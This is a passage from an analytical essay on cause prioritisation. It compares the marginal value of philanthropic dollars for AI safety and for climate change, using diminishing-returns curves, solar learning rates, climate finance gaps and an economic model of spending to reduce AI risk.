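η also describes how much more a funder could spend by lowering its standards. If a funder halved the good it required from each dollar, it could spend twice as much in total under logarithmic returns, and over six times as much with an η of 0.375. We should expect such a large increase if there are a few superb charities, many good ones and a huge number of mediocre ones.

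Open Philanthropy didn't mean 0.375 to apply to every field. GiveWell's charities mostly distribute things like vaccines and vitamin supplements, which they can do in one district after another. Open Philanthropy expected research and advocacy to have returns closer to logarithmic, because they rely more on people who are hard to find.

It still holds this view under its new name, Coefficient Giving. According to its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), GiveWell's curve is flatter than Coefficient's, partly because of the kind of projects GiveWell supports and partly because GiveWell has many other funders. In July 2026 Coefficient halved the standard for its own global health and wellbeing grants and raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion. That 5.7-fold increase is close to what the flatter curve predicts. The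 match is partly luck, since GiveWell's other donors also affect its curve and Coefficient describes the increase as a one-off.

AI safety and much of climate philanthropy consist mainly of research and advocacy, so an η between 0.5 and 1 seems reasonable for both, with 0.375 as a useful lower extreme. But this range comes from a funder's prior and one study of the number of first-rate people in a field, so it could easily be wrong.

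### How much does the curve change the answer?

Suppose climate change and AI risk are equally large and lie on the same curve, so that a given amount of money would buy the same progress on either. The advantage of giving to AI safety is then

advantage = (climate spending ÷ AI safety spending)^η

CPI's preliminary total for climate finance in 2025 was about 3,700 times the $554 million that philanthropists gave to AI safety that year. With logarithmic returns, the next dollar would do 3,700 times as much good in AI safety as in climate. With an η of 0.375, it would do about 22 times as much (3,700^0.375).

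| What one compares | η = 1 (logarithmic) | η = 0.5 (square root) | η = 0.375 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All climate finance, 2025, with AI safety philanthropy, 2025 | 3,700 | 61 | 22 |
| Climate foundations and public research, mostly 2024, with AI safety philanthropy and government institutes, 2025 | 81 | 9 | 5.2 |
| Climate foundations, 2024, with AI safety philanthropy, 2025 | 11 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Climate foundations, 2024, with AI safety philanthropy, 2026, expected | 3.3 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

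The advantage ranges from 1.6 to 3,700, depending only on which total and curve one chooses, not on one's views about climate change or AI. Only the top left figure is above 80,000 Hours' hundredfold threshold.

That figure is also the hardest to defend, because it applies a law about one-off problems to a total that is mostly construction and equipment. Logarithmic returns are more plausible for the lower rows, which compare grants and research, but the gaps in those rows are much smaller. If the two problems are equally large, that leaves an extra dollar doing about 2 to 80 times as much good in AI safety as in climate change.

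Adjusting the tractability scores can make the three-factor formula give the same answers. With an η of 0.375, a field with 3,700 times the money is 170 times as tractable, because doubling a large budget buys much more than doubling a small one. Dividing 3,700 by 170 gives 22 again. The original mistake was holding tractability constant. *Against neglectedness* similarly argues that 80,000 Hours' approach ignores how steeply returns diminish, although diminishing returns are the whole reason to care about neglectedness.

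The relationship between spending and the good it does may also differ between the two fields. In that case, the spending ratio isn't enough to calculate the advantage, and one has to estimate how much good the next dollar would do in each field.

#### Annual or cumulative spending?

In Cotton-Barratt's derivation, R is the total spent on the problem so far, but the ratios above mostly use a single year's spending. Vaintrob warns that one year's figures can mislead when spending in one of the fields is changing quickly, and AI safety funding clearly is.

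Climate foundations gave about $22 billion between 2019 and 2024. If their giving stayed at $6 billion a year, they will have given about $34 billion by the end of 2026. For AI safety, steady growth from $9 million in 2017 to Coefficient's $168 million in 2024 would mean about $0.45 billion between 2019 and 2024. Adding the figures for 2025 and 2026 brings the total to $2.8 billion. By this rough count, climate has received about 12 times as much as AI safety, while the annual ratio for 2026 is only 3.3. (The count leaves out climate giving before 2019 and other AI funders in 2024, which push the ratio in opposite directions.)

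Cumulative spending is the better measure for discoveries, since a result from 2020 doesn't have to be found again. For work that must be repeated, such as testing each new model release, annual spending is better. AI safety involves both kinds of work, and some research on 2019 systems is probably no longer very useful.

Future spending matters too. Cotton-Barratt points out that if we don't do a piece of research now, somebody will probably do it later, so the benefit of funding it today is often getting the result sooner. If both fields kept receiving their 2026 amounts for another ten years, the cumulative ratio would fall from 12 to about 4.5. How much that future money should count depends on when dangerous AI systems arrive, since research done after a catastrophe can't prevent it.

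### When returns increase

Some projects need a lot of money before they achieve anything. Šimčikas (2020), in *A cause can be too neglected*, describes looking into the welfare of baitfish, fish raised for stocking, and rodents fed to pet snakes. Almost nobody was working on these problems, which at first seemed an advantage. Šimčikas later decided it was also a disadvantage, because anyone who started would have to pay the set-up costs.

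Giving each dollar where it does the most good can fail when a project has set-up costs. Suppose a laboratory costs $20 million to build and then produces one useful result for every $1 million. An existing charity produces one result for every $2 million. A donor with $50 million who considers each million separately will always choose the charity, because the laboratory's first million produces nothing, and will get 25 results. Putting all the money into the laboratory would have produced 30. When returns increase with spending, donors do better to concentrate their money and coordinate with each other than to spread it out.

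Donny Feng argues that returns usually follow an S-shape, starting slowly, then rising steeply, then flattening out. One of Feng's examples is solar power. Renewable energy received a record $386 billion in the first half of 2025, but solar panels still produced only about 7% of the world's electricity, so Feng thinks solar is near the start of the steep part. More investment would also encourage countries to build the grids and storage that make solar more useful. (Falling costs are a large part of this story and need separate treatment.)

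If Feng is right, a crowded field may be a good place for a government with billions to spend. The implication is less clear for a donor with $1 million, which would have added about 0.0003% to those six months of investment. Rising returns in a field also don't mean that the next dollar does more good there than elsewhere, and Feng doesn't claim that well-funded fields are generally better.

Thresholds are a less serious problem for the neglectedness argument than they first appear. Returns can diminish in expectation even when success is all-or-nothing, as it is for a bill, which doesn't become law with 49% support. Cotton-Barratt's model of a single problem has this kind of threshold, and it still gives diminishing expected returns because nobody knows where the threshold is.

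The argument fails when people know roughly how much spending a problem needs. A commenter on Kwa's post gives the example of a COVID vaccine at the start of the pandemic, when nobody had spent anything on one. Doubling spending from $1 million to $2 million would not have vaccinated billions of people, but doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion might have. The commenter therefore calls logarithmic returns an "ignorance prior", an assumption to use until one learns something about the problem.

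Returns can't increase forever, because there are only so many lives to save and the chance of extinction can't fall below zero. An intervention that is extremely cheap at a small scale must therefore do less good per dollar at some point as it grows.

AI safety as a whole has probably done most of its set-up work, since it had over 100 active organisations in 2025. The early part of an S-curve, where each extra dollar does more good than the last, seems more relevant to new specialities within the field, which may have no experienced researchers to train newcomers.

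### What if other donors know what they are doing?

Even if returns diminish within each field, the next dollar won't necessarily do more good in the field with less money. If all donors had the same values and information and gave each dollar where it would do the most good, they would shift money between fields until the last dollar did equal good in each. A field would then have a small budget because it had few good opportunities, and the next dollar would do about as much good there as in any other field.

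Real donors are far from this, but they don't choose at random either. If climate foundations gave 11 times as much as AI safety donors because they had judged the opportunities correctly, then under logarithmic returns climate change would have to be 11 times as large or as tractable. So anyone who infers that an extra dollar does 11 times as much good in AI safety has to believe that climate donors care about different things or have made a mistake.

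In this case that is quite easy to believe. Most climate foundations exist to work on climate change, and few have considered AI safety and rejected it. People who value future generations as much as those alive today also have unusual values, so they should expect other donors to miss opportunities that matter to them. Vaintrob suggests asking how much more one cares about a problem than society does, instead of counting its budget. This could be the better guide, because a difference in how much people care could explain why others have left good opportunities unfunded.

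The criticism has more force within AI safety. Coefficient Giving employs specialists to find the best grants in the field. A small donor who finds a project that Coefficient declined to fund has reason to wonder whether its staff knew something the donor doesn't.

### Neglected solutions to well-funded problems

How much good a grant does depends on what it pays for, and a well-funded problem can contain work that hardly anybody funds. For example, climate foundations gave $6 billion in 2024, but philanthropists give less than $15 million a year to work on aircraft contrails.

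Contrails are only a small part of the climate problem, so a contrail grant isn't 400 times as good as an average climate grant. If contrails cause 2% of the damage from climate change, then with logarithmic returns and equal tractability, the next dollar would do 8 times as much good (0.02 × 400) on contrails as in climate philanthropy generally. That would make up most of the elevenfold gap with AI safety in 2025, and more than the 3.3-fold gap expected for 2026.

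The calculation works only if the size of the problem and the amount of money cover the same thing. Crediting contrail research with the whole benefit of stopping climate change, while counting only $15 million of spending, would exaggerate its value fiftyfold. According to Vaintrob, people often make this mistake, defining a problem broadly when they judge its importance and narrowly when they add up the money. The case for AI safety has a version of it too. It is wrong to compare the whole risk of an AI catastrophe with philanthropic spending alone, because that risk also depends on the work of companies and governments.

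AI safety also has neglected areas. Funding a speciality that received $2 million in 2025 and could address 5% of the risk would, on the same assumptions, be about 14 times as good as the field's average. A fair comparison is therefore between the best available climate grant and the best available AI safety grant, and each field's total spending is little help in judging either grant.

A neglected solution may still be a poor place to give, because there may be no organisation to fund. Another commenter on Kwa's post had assessed adaptation to extreme heat as a possible area for grants and found no organisations working on it. A patient funder could create some, but that takes years, and the first grants would mostly cover set-up costs.

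How finely to divide a problem depends on the decision. A grantmaker can look for the solution that is most neglected this year. Someone choosing a degree has to guess which skills will be useful in ten or twenty years. By then, other people may have funded today's neglected solutions or shown that they don't work, so the state of the broader field is probably the better guide.

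## Do falling clean-technology costs show that climate spending has rising returns?

Solar power, Feng's example of increasing returns, is the best reason to think that climate money becomes more useful as the field grows. Governments and early buyers paid for panels when they were expensive, the panels became cheaper, and a dollar now buys about nine times as much solar electricity as it did in 2010. If each dollar helps later dollars achieve more, giving to a well-funded field could do more good than giving to a neglected one. This history suggests that early spending on solar had very high returns. It is much weaker evidence that the next dollar will too, because each new panel now adds little to what manufacturers know, and investors build solar farms without help.

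### Wright's law

In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright noticed that aeroplanes became cheaper in a regular way as manufacturers built more of them. Economists call the pattern Wright's law, or a learning curve, and *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) describes it as a power law:

unit cost = c0 × (X ÷ X0)^(−b)

X is the number of units that manufacturers have ever made, c0 is what a unit cost when that number was X0, and b measures how quickly the cost falls. The learning rate is the percentage fall with each doubling of X:

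learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

A learning rate of 20% corresponds to a b of about 0.32. Suppose a solar panel costs $100 when manufacturers have made 1,000 of them.

| Panels made so far | Cost of a panel | Saving from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100 | – |
| 2,000 | $80 | $20 |
| 4,000 | $64 | $16 |
| 8,000 | $51.20 | $12.80 |

Three doublings cut the cost by 49% rather than 60%, because each 20% comes off a smaller number.

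Early studies of many products found learning rates of about 20%, but *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) warns that those examples were almost surely a biased sample, because people tend to study products that improved. It estimates a rate of 23% for solar panels. In *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026) estimate 34% for whole solar plants and 25% for onshore wind farms.

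### How far have costs fallen?

Abraham and colleagues cite the International Renewable Energy Agency's (IRENA's) figures for cost falls from 2010 to 2024. Dardour and colleagues at IRENA have since extended the figures to 2025.

| | Fall, 2010–2024 | Fall, 2010–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | About 90% | 89% |
| Onshore wind | 70% | 71% |
| Offshore wind | 62% | 63% |
| Battery storage | 93% | 95% |

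The first three rows show the cost of electricity over a plant's life, while IRENA's 2025 battery figure is the cost of installing the battery. Some other clean technologies became more expensive. Electricity from new hydropower plants cost 41% more in 2025 than in 2010, and from new geothermal plants 53% more.

Solar electricity has also stopped getting cheaper, at least for now. According to IRENA's *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2024* (2025), the cost of installing solar plants fell by more than 10% in 2024, but the cost of their electricity rose by 0.6%. In 2025 installation costs fell by another 6%, but the cost of electricity stayed at $44 per megawatt-hour, mainly because borrowing became more expensive. Battery costs are still falling quickly, by nearly 30% in 2025. Dardour and colleagues expect the cost of installing solar plants to fall by around 40% by 2035, and onshore wind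 farms by around 20%, compared with 88% and 59% between 2010 and 2025.

### A forecast from 2022

*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) is the most influential use of Wright's law in this debate. It begins by showing that earlier models underestimated how fast the cost of solar systems would fall. Nine teams of modellers had produced 2,905 projections for 2010 to 2020. The projected fall averaged 2.6% a year and never reached 6%, while the actual fall was 15% a year.

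Way and his co-authors used a version of Wright's law that gives a range of likely costs. Researchers had already tested this method on about 50 technologies by forecasting later costs from only the data available at past dates. Across roughly 6,000 such forecasts, the errors were about as large as the method predicted.

They then compared the cost of three futures. The world stops using fossil fuels by around 2050 in the "Fast Transition" and by around 2070 in the "Slow Transition", while fossil fuels stay dominant in "No Transition". The Fast Transition had about an 80% chance of being cheaper than No Transition, before counting any harm from climate change. The expected saving to 2070 was around $12 trillion at a discount rate of 1.4% and $5 trillion at 5%. In 2050, the world would spend more on electricity grids under the Fast Transition than under No Transition ($670 billion a year compared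 with $530 billion), but the whole energy system would cost less ($5.9 trillion a year compared with $6.3 trillion).

Events since 2022 fit the forecast reasonably well. Solar capacity grew by 27% in 2025, which at a 20% learning rate should have cut costs by about 7%, and installation costs fell by about 6%. But the forecast was for the cost of solar electricity, which didn't fall, and solar is growing more slowly than the 44% a year it averaged over the 30 years before the forecast. The Fast Transition allows for some slowing, and the method allows for a few bad years. Even so, it isn't clear that the world is on that path, since it still invests more than $1 trillion a year in fossil fuels.

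Way and colleagues estimate the saving from replacing a whole energy system. Even if they are right, a donor still needs to know what one more dollar would add. A large total saving also gives governments and companies a selfish reason to pay for most of the transition themselves.

### The argument for rising returns

Abraham and colleagues argue in their 2026 edition that early policy support and investment made renewable energy a competitive investment, and that as clean technologies get cheaper, each climate dollar can cut more emissions.

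Wright's law gives this a mathematical form. Adding up the cost of every panel ever made shows that total spending is proportional to X^(1−b), so

panels made = constant × (total spending)^(1 ÷ (1 − b))

With a 20% learning rate, the exponent is about 1.5, so doubling total spending multiplies the number of panels by 2.8. In the isoelastic formula for the value of the next dollar, η would be about −0.5, which means the next dollar would buy more panels the more the world had already spent, so neglect would be a reason not to give.

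Cotton-Barratt reads the same curve in the opposite way, as a case of logarithmic returns. He assumes that the effort people put into learning to produce something cheaply is proportional to how much they produce, and that breakthroughs multiply, so two that would each halve the cost together cut it to a quarter. If returns to learning are logarithmic, each doubling of production brings the same number of breakthroughs, and each breakthrough takes the same percentage off the cost. The cost therefore falls by a constant percentage with each doubling, which is Wright's law.

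The two readings are compatible because they measure different things. In the example above, the first saving, of $20, took 1,000 more panels, and the third, of only $12.80, took 4,000. So returns diminish if we measure what people learn, but increase if we measure how many panels a dollar buys, since panels keep getting cheaper.

A donor wants to count emissions avoided, which neither of these quite measures. A panel in a country with little solar power usually displaces coal or gas. In a country with a lot of solar, some of the electricity is wasted because the panels all generate during the same sunny hours. Dardour and colleagues report that daytime prices are falling in some markets and that grid operators more often have to cut solar farms' output. Cheap batteries help, and about a quarter of the large-scale solar capacity completed in 2025 came with them. But at some point emissions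 avoided must grow more slowly than the number of panels, so a curve for panels overstates the returns to climate spending.

### How much does one more panel teach?

The formula also gives an estimate of how much an extra purchase helps later buyers. One more unit raises cumulative production by a fraction 1/X, which lowers the cost of every later unit by a fraction b/X. So

learning benefit of one more unit ≈ b × (value of future purchases) ÷ X

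This is large when a technology is new, because X is small. It shrinks as the technology matures, unless future purchases grow as fast as X. *FTT:Power* (2012), which describes a model of the world's electricity sector, similarly states that the same number of extra sales reduces the cost of a new technology more than that of a mature one.

We can apply the formula roughly to solar power. In 2025 the world added 511 gigawatts (GW) at about $0.67 billion per GW. Ten more years of purchases at that pace would have a present value of about $2.6 trillion, using a 5% discount rate. The table uses the same $2.6 trillion for 2010, when the world had about 40 GW of solar power, and assumes a 20% learning rate.

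| | 2010 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative capacity, GW | 40 | 2,392 |
| Cost of one more GW, billions of dollars | 5.6 | 0.67 |
| Learning benefit of one more GW, billions of dollars | 21 | 0.35 |
| Learning benefit ÷ cost | 3.8 | 0.5 |

On these assumptions, someone who paid for a gigawatt of solar power in 2010 saved later buyers nearly four times what it cost. Almost none of that saving went to the person who paid, which is a good argument for the subsidies of that period. By 2025 the saving to later buyers was only about half the cost, though it would be about equal to the cost with a learning rate of 34%. That is still substantial, but the benefit per dollar is falling, so the returns to learning are diminishing.

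The calculation also assumes that the extra gigawatt would not have been built otherwise. If it replaces one that a company would have built the next year, it brings the learning forward by a year and adds little else.

#### Cheap solar and other people's money

A dollar spent on solar power in 2025 bought nine times as much electricity as a dollar spent in 2010. But in 2025 more than 90% of new large renewable projects produced electricity more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil fuel plant, according to Dardour and colleagues, so investors would have paid for many of them anyway. If none of the electricity bought with a 2010 dollar would have been produced without it, but over 89% of the electricity bought with a 2025 dollar would have been, then the 2025 dollar added less electricity than the 2010 dollar did.

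*FTT:Power* describes an "avalanche effect" in which a technology crosses a threshold and becomes competitive, sells more, gets cheaper and then sells more again. A subsidy that brings this forward by several years may be among the best uses of public money, but the same subsidy a decade later adds much less.

Some solar projects still need help, particularly in poorer countries. The real cost of capital for a fully contracted project is around 3% in countries such as the United States and Australia but over 10% in the riskiest economies. Nearly all of a solar farm's costs come at the start, so a high interest rate can make it uncompetitive however cheap the panels are. Dardour and colleagues cite research finding that well-designed long-term contracts can cut the cost of electricity by 30–40% through better financing alone. A donor who helps a government write such contracts may therefore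 do more good than one who buys panels.

### Did deployment cause the fall in costs?

All of this assumes that building more solar panels made them cheaper. But cheaper panels also led people to buy more of them, and general progress in materials and electronics would have reduced costs somewhat regardless of how many panels people bought.

Nordhaus, in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, argues that these effects are very hard to separate and that estimates of learning will generally be too high. In their supplement, Way and colleagues set out his reasoning in a simple model, which gives

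apparent b = (a + b × d) ÷ (d + a × ε)

Here a is how fast costs would fall each year regardless of production, d is how fast demand would grow each year if prices stayed the same, and ε is how strongly buyers respond to lower prices. Suppose a is 3%, d is 20%, ε is 1 and the true b is 0.2, which means a learning rate of 13%. A researcher who plots cost against production will find an apparent b of 0.30, which means a learning rate of 19%. If production had no effect on cost, the researcher would still find a learning rate of about 9%.

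Leaving out research spending adds to the bias. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) notes that a simple learning curve credits deployment with the savings that came from research and development. Someone who used the curve to choose between subsidising solar farms and funding laboratories would favour the solar farms too much. In Japan, according to a National Academies account of a talk on the subject, solar costs barely moved during the basic research phase and fell quickly only once a lot of money went into applied research.

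IRENA's regional estimates also suggest that learning rates don't measure cause and effect very well. The learning rate for solar plants is 49% in Europe, 22% in China and 15% in Brazil. Europe's rate is probably higher because panels made in China lowered costs there, and the calculation divides this fall among a small number of doublings of European capacity. European builders are unlikely to be learning twice as fast as Chinese ones. Some of the recent decline was also in prices rather than costs. Panel prices dropped by about two thirds between 2022 and 2024, mainly because Chinese companies built so many factories that competition nearly eliminated their profit margins. Investment in clean technology factories has since halved.

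The best evidence that producing more of a technology lowers its cost comes from the Second World War. In *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) gathered data on American military production. The government ordered tanks to win the war, not because they had become cheaper, which largely rules out reverse causation. Production also rose steeply and then fell, which makes the effect of experience easier to separate from a steady trend over time. They found that growing experience and the general trend contributed about equally to the fall in costs. In a seminar summary published by INET Oxford, they concluded that this supports using demand to make critical technologies cheaper.

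A tank factory in 1943 is not very similar to a solar panel factory, so the figure of one half is only a rough guide. If it applies to solar, the values in the last row of the earlier table fall by half, to 1.9 in 2010 and about 0.25 in 2025. Buying solar power in 2010 still looks like a bargain, even ignoring the emissions it prevented. In 2025, learning is a fairly minor reason to buy more.

Way and colleagues' Fast Transition continues existing trends and is cheaper whether costs fall with production or simply with time, so they mostly don't need to know which is true. But donors need to know, because if costs fall with time alone, their money doesn't speed up the fall.

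### Technologies that are still expensive

According to the formula, the learning benefit is largest for technologies with little production so far and a large future market. Most current spending goes elsewhere. Abraham and colleagues found that nearly 95% of mitigation finance goes to energy, transport and buildings, where many technologies are mature. Industry received $29 billion of climate finance in 2024, or 1.4% of the total. Abraham and colleagues recommend that public funders move money away from technologies that investors are already willing to fund.

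Suppose manufacturers have sold 1,000 electric furnaces for industrial heat at $1 million each, and future purchases will be worth $20 billion. If the price falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative sales (a 20% learning rate), buying one more furnace saves later buyers $6.4 million. Even if there is only a one-in-four chance that sales lower the price at all, the expected saving is $1.6 million, which is more than the furnace costs.

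A one-in-four chance may be too high for a technology picked at random. Way and colleagues say the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation, and that solar, wind and batteries are among the few exceptions. Some costs have risen, and the speaker in the National Academies account gave American and French nuclear reactors as examples. Technologies made of many small identical units tend to improve faster, but this explains only a small part of the differences in how fast technologies improve.

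Carbon removal, which takes carbon dioxide out of the air, is a difficult case. The most similar technology with a long record is carbon capture at industrial sites, which companies have used for 50 years to help extract oil, and its costs haven't fallen. Machines that capture carbon from the air are different enough that their costs might fall. But carbon removal also has few natural customers, because buyers get no product that is useful in itself, so the value of future purchases depends almost entirely on governments.

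Advanced geothermal power looks more promising. Ordinary geothermal plants need natural reservoirs of hot water or steam, but advanced plants create their own by fracturing hot rock, so they could work in many more places. At some American projects the cost of a well has fallen by more than half, and the IEA projects that advanced plants could become up to 80% cheaper by 2035. Technology companies have started signing long-term contracts for the power, which is good for the technology but also means donors may not have long before private money arrives.

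A high learning rate doesn't guarantee that a technology will be widely used. Dardour and colleagues estimate that concentrated solar power, which uses mirrors to collect heat, has a learning rate of 37%, higher than that of solar panels. But the world has only 8.4 GW of it, and its electricity costs 2.6 times as much as electricity from panels. Most buyers chose panels, so few people benefited as concentrated solar power became cheaper.

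### Advocacy and leverage

Donors can rarely afford to buy enough of a technology to move it along its learning curve. The $6 billion that climate foundations gave in 2024 would have paid for less than 2% of the solar capacity the world added in 2025. Donors can instead try to influence how governments spend.

Founders Pledge, an organisation that helps entrepreneurs give to charity, takes this approach. In *Meeting the Moment* (2025), a report on its climate fund, the fund's manager, Johannes Ackva, says that climate philanthropy is about 1/200th of all climate spending. He advises donors to support groups that steer the much larger public budgets and to look for promising technologies that other donors have overlooked.

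Climate spending is 200 times as large as philanthropy, but a donated dollar doesn't influence $200 of it, since most of the money is private and a campaign may change nothing. Founders Pledge says that for a grant to work, it must fill a funding gap, a charity must do the advocacy, the advocacy must change a policy, that policy must alter conditions in the country that adopts it, and those conditions must affect the rest of the world (for example, by making a technology cheaper everywhere). It also warns that the politics may be too hard, companies may not trust a policy to last, and a later government may weaken or repeal it.

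Suppose a charity spends $2 million campaigning for a $1 billion programme to build the first low-carbon steel plants. The campaign has a 3% chance of being the reason the programme goes ahead, the programme has a 50% chance of surviving the next election, and a dollar of the programme does half as much good as a dollar in the donor's hands. The campaign is then worth $7.5 million, or nearly four times its cost. If all three estimates are twice too high, it is worth less than half its cost. Leverage can make a climate grant very good, but the $2 trillion figure does not show how much leverage a grant has.

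The fund's grants fit the analysis of learning fairly well, since many of them support policy on technologies that are not yet competitive. The fund granted nearly $40 million in 2025. When Breakthrough Energy, the largest funder of advocacy on energy innovation, closed its policy programme that March, Founders Pledge gave $3.5 million within a month to keep some of the work going. It also gave $1 million to coordinate eight conservative groups defending the Loan Programs Office, which lends to new energy projects. Founders Pledge says most climate philanthropists were then defending tax credits for mature technologies. Congress cut support for renewables but kept the office and tax credits for newer technologies.

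Founders Pledge counts this as a success, and it may be one. A grant that raised the office's chance of survival by even a few percentage points would probably have been well worth $1 million. But the Energy Secretary praised the office as an efficient way to pay for energy security, so it might have survived without the campaign. The law also gave the office a new "Energy Dominance Financing" programme with $1 billion of funding authority, and it is unclear how much of that will go to low-carbon energy.

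## Should spending be judged against what is needed?

Climate change gets far more money than AI safety, but it may also need far more. Replacing the world's power stations, vehicles and boilers will cost trillions of dollars even if done efficiently, while a research problem might cost a few billion to solve. Some people therefore prefer to judge a problem by its funding gap, the difference between actual spending and an estimate of what reaching a goal would cost. A problem is relatively neglected if it receives little compared with other problems, and absolutely neglected if it receives little compared with what it needs.

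Spending on climate change falls short of what is needed by at least $4 trillion a year. The gap for AI safety is probably smaller in dollars, but spending on it seems to cover a much smaller share of what is needed. Neither gap is a good guide to where the next dollar would do the most good.

### How much does climate change need?

CPI estimates that limiting warming to 1.5°C will take at least $6.2 trillion a year by 2035. Its preliminary total for 2025 is $2.06 trillion, a third of that.

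The $6.2 trillion is the low end of a range, and Abraham and colleagues stress that it isn't a target. It covers only mitigation and is an annual average for 2031–35, when the average scenario requires $9 trillion a year. In 2024, the world spent about $1.8 trillion on mitigation in the sectors the estimate covers, which is 29% of the minimum and 20% of the average.

Climate Policy Initiative (CPI) compiles estimates of these needs from existing reports instead of modelling them itself. According to its *Assessing Top-Down Climate Finance Needs* (2025), CPI searched nearly 100 reports for estimates, sorted them into its own categories, and recorded the lowest, average and highest figure for each technology. If three studies put the annual need for renewables at $150 billion, $350 billion and $300–450 billion, CPI records a range of $150–450 billion and an average of about $292 billion. It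 then adds up the figures across sectors.

The lowest total can therefore mix incompatible scenarios. Suppose one study estimates that power needs $1 trillion and transport $3 trillion, and another estimates the reverse. Each plan costs $4 trillion, but the lower figures for each sector add up to $2 trillion. If CPI still uses this method, $6.2 trillion may be less than any consistent plan would cost. The estimate also leaves out most of rail, aviation, waste and training, because few studies cover them.

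Mitigation finance grew by an average of 15% a year from 2019 to 2024. If it continued to grow at that rate, it would reach $6.2 trillion in 2033. At its most recent growth rate of 7%, it would take about ten years longer. At the 2.5% growth that CPI estimates for all climate finance in 2025, it would take until the 2070s.

#### Which goal, and which cost?

A less ambitious temperature goal would cost less. NRDC's *Getting from Here to There* reports that 98 developing countries have estimated the cost of their national climate pledges, for a total of $455–584 billion a year. A group of experts who started from the Paris Agreement's targets estimated that developing countries other than China would need $2.3–2.5 trillion a year by 2030, about four to five times as much. The pledge total is lower partly because some countries published no costs and partly because the pledges are too weak to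 hold warming to 1.5°C. Few institutions publish investment needs for any goal but 1.5°C, so the cost of a goal such as 2°C is hard to estimate.

Estimates also change over time. According to Climate Funds Update, the IPCC projected in 2018 that the world's energy system would need about $2.4 trillion a year between 2016 and 2035, or 2.5% of world GDP. Newer totals are higher partly because they cover more than energy. Delay also raises them, because the world has to build later whatever it fails to build this decade.

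The choice between full and incremental cost matters even more for the size of the gap. Suppose 10 million drivers a year must switch from $34,000 petrol cars to $40,000 electric ones. The need is $400 billion a year at full cost and $60 billion at incremental cost. Climate Policy Initiative (CPI) mostly uses full cost in its estimates. It warns readers not to treat them as additional to what the world would invest anyway, because much of the money would otherwise go to high-carbon equipment. Closing the $4.1 trillion gap would therefore add less than $4.1 trillion to total spending. Using incremental cost throughout would lower the figures for both spending and need, so the share of the need that the world already meets might not change much.

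### The goals for developing countries

At COP29, the 2024 United Nations climate talks, governments set a goal of at least $300 billion a year for developing countries by 2035, with developed countries taking the lead. By the OECD's count, developed countries provided or mobilised $136.7 billion in 2024, a little under half the goal.

The same decision "calls on" everyone to raise the total to $1.3 trillion a year from all sources. Carbon Brief's *COP30 what does the Baku to Belem roadmap mean for climate finance* notes that "calls on" is the weakest form of request in a UN legal text, and that the decision doesn't specify who should provide the money.

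The $1.3 trillion matches a calculation by the expert group, which advises the governments that host the talks. *Delivering an integrated climate finance agenda* (Bhattacharya, Songwe and colleagues, 2025) sets out the calculation as follows.

1. Developing countries other than China will need $3.2 trillion a year by 2035. This includes $2.05 trillion for clean energy, $400 billion for adaptation, $350 billion for damage that adaptation can't prevent, $350 billion for nature and $50 billion for workers and regions that lose out.
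2. These countries can raise $1.9 trillion of it themselves, $1.15 trillion from public budgets and $750 billion from private sources.
3. The other $1.3 trillion has to come from abroad. Private investors would provide half, development banks and climate funds $300 billion, and aid and other cheap finance $350 billion.

Money from abroad was about $190 billion in 2022, so it would have to grow nearly sevenfold. The $300 billion goal comes from the group's previous report, *Raising ambition and accelerating delivery of climate finance* (Bhattacharya, Songwe and colleagues, 2024), which proposed that developed countries triple their earlier promise of $100 billion.

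The group describes its figures as deductions from the Paris targets and "not a 'first bid' in a negotiation". That is fair for the $3.2 trillion, but the split between domestic and foreign money is a judgement about what each source could provide. The group's ranges for the foreign sources add up to between $770 billion and $1.655 trillion. Oxford Smith School's *A COP29 Climate Finance Target That Makes Economic Sense* (2024) ran 12,000 scenarios and found that economic reasoning could justify a goal of between $0.3 trillion and $9.5 trillion a year, with a median of $1.7 trillion. Negotiators had overlooked factors including the discount rate and whether rich countries should make up for past shortfalls.

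Governments made little further progress at COP31 in Antalya in November 2026. They adopted a decision on a climate finance work programme but failed to agree on the main political text, according to Chatterjee and Kung's *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026).

A comparison of CPI's spending figures with the expert group's 2024 estimates of need shows where the gap is largest.

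| | Spending, 2024, billions of dollars | Need, 2035, billions of dollars | Share of need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 822 | 2,600–3,100 | 27–32% |
| China | 737 | 1,300–1,500 | 49–57% |
| Other developing countries | 426 | 3,100–3,500 | 12–14% |

These shares are somewhat too low, because the expert group counts things, such as power grids, that CPI mostly leaves out. Even so, the share of need that is met is about four times as large in China as in other developing countries. Someone who cares about absolute neglectedness should therefore be much more interested in Nigeria or Pakistan than in climate change as a whole.

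### What does AI safety need?

Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for AI safety. The closest is IFP's costing of the American testing centre CAISI, which covers one office in one country.

The field's youth only partly explains this. Nobody knows which AI safety research would be enough, so there is no list of things to price. For climate change, an engineer can work out roughly how many wind turbines, heat pumps and power lines a country needs and look up what they cost.

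Economists have instead asked how much it would be worth paying to reduce the risk. The best-known answer comes from Jones (2025), a Stanford economist, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* He starts from the fact that American agencies value a life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). He also notes that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

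The model adds an assumption about what the money achieves. In the main version:

- AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and the danger comes once, in ten years' time.
- Spending can remove at most half of this risk.
- Each year's worth of GDP halves the removable part.
- The welfare of future generations counts for nothing.

So

remaining risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × (1/2)^(years of GDP spent)

Jones finds that the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP in each of the ten years, or 1.58 years of GDP in total. Spending this much lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows how the result changes when he varies one assumption at a time.

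| Change | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
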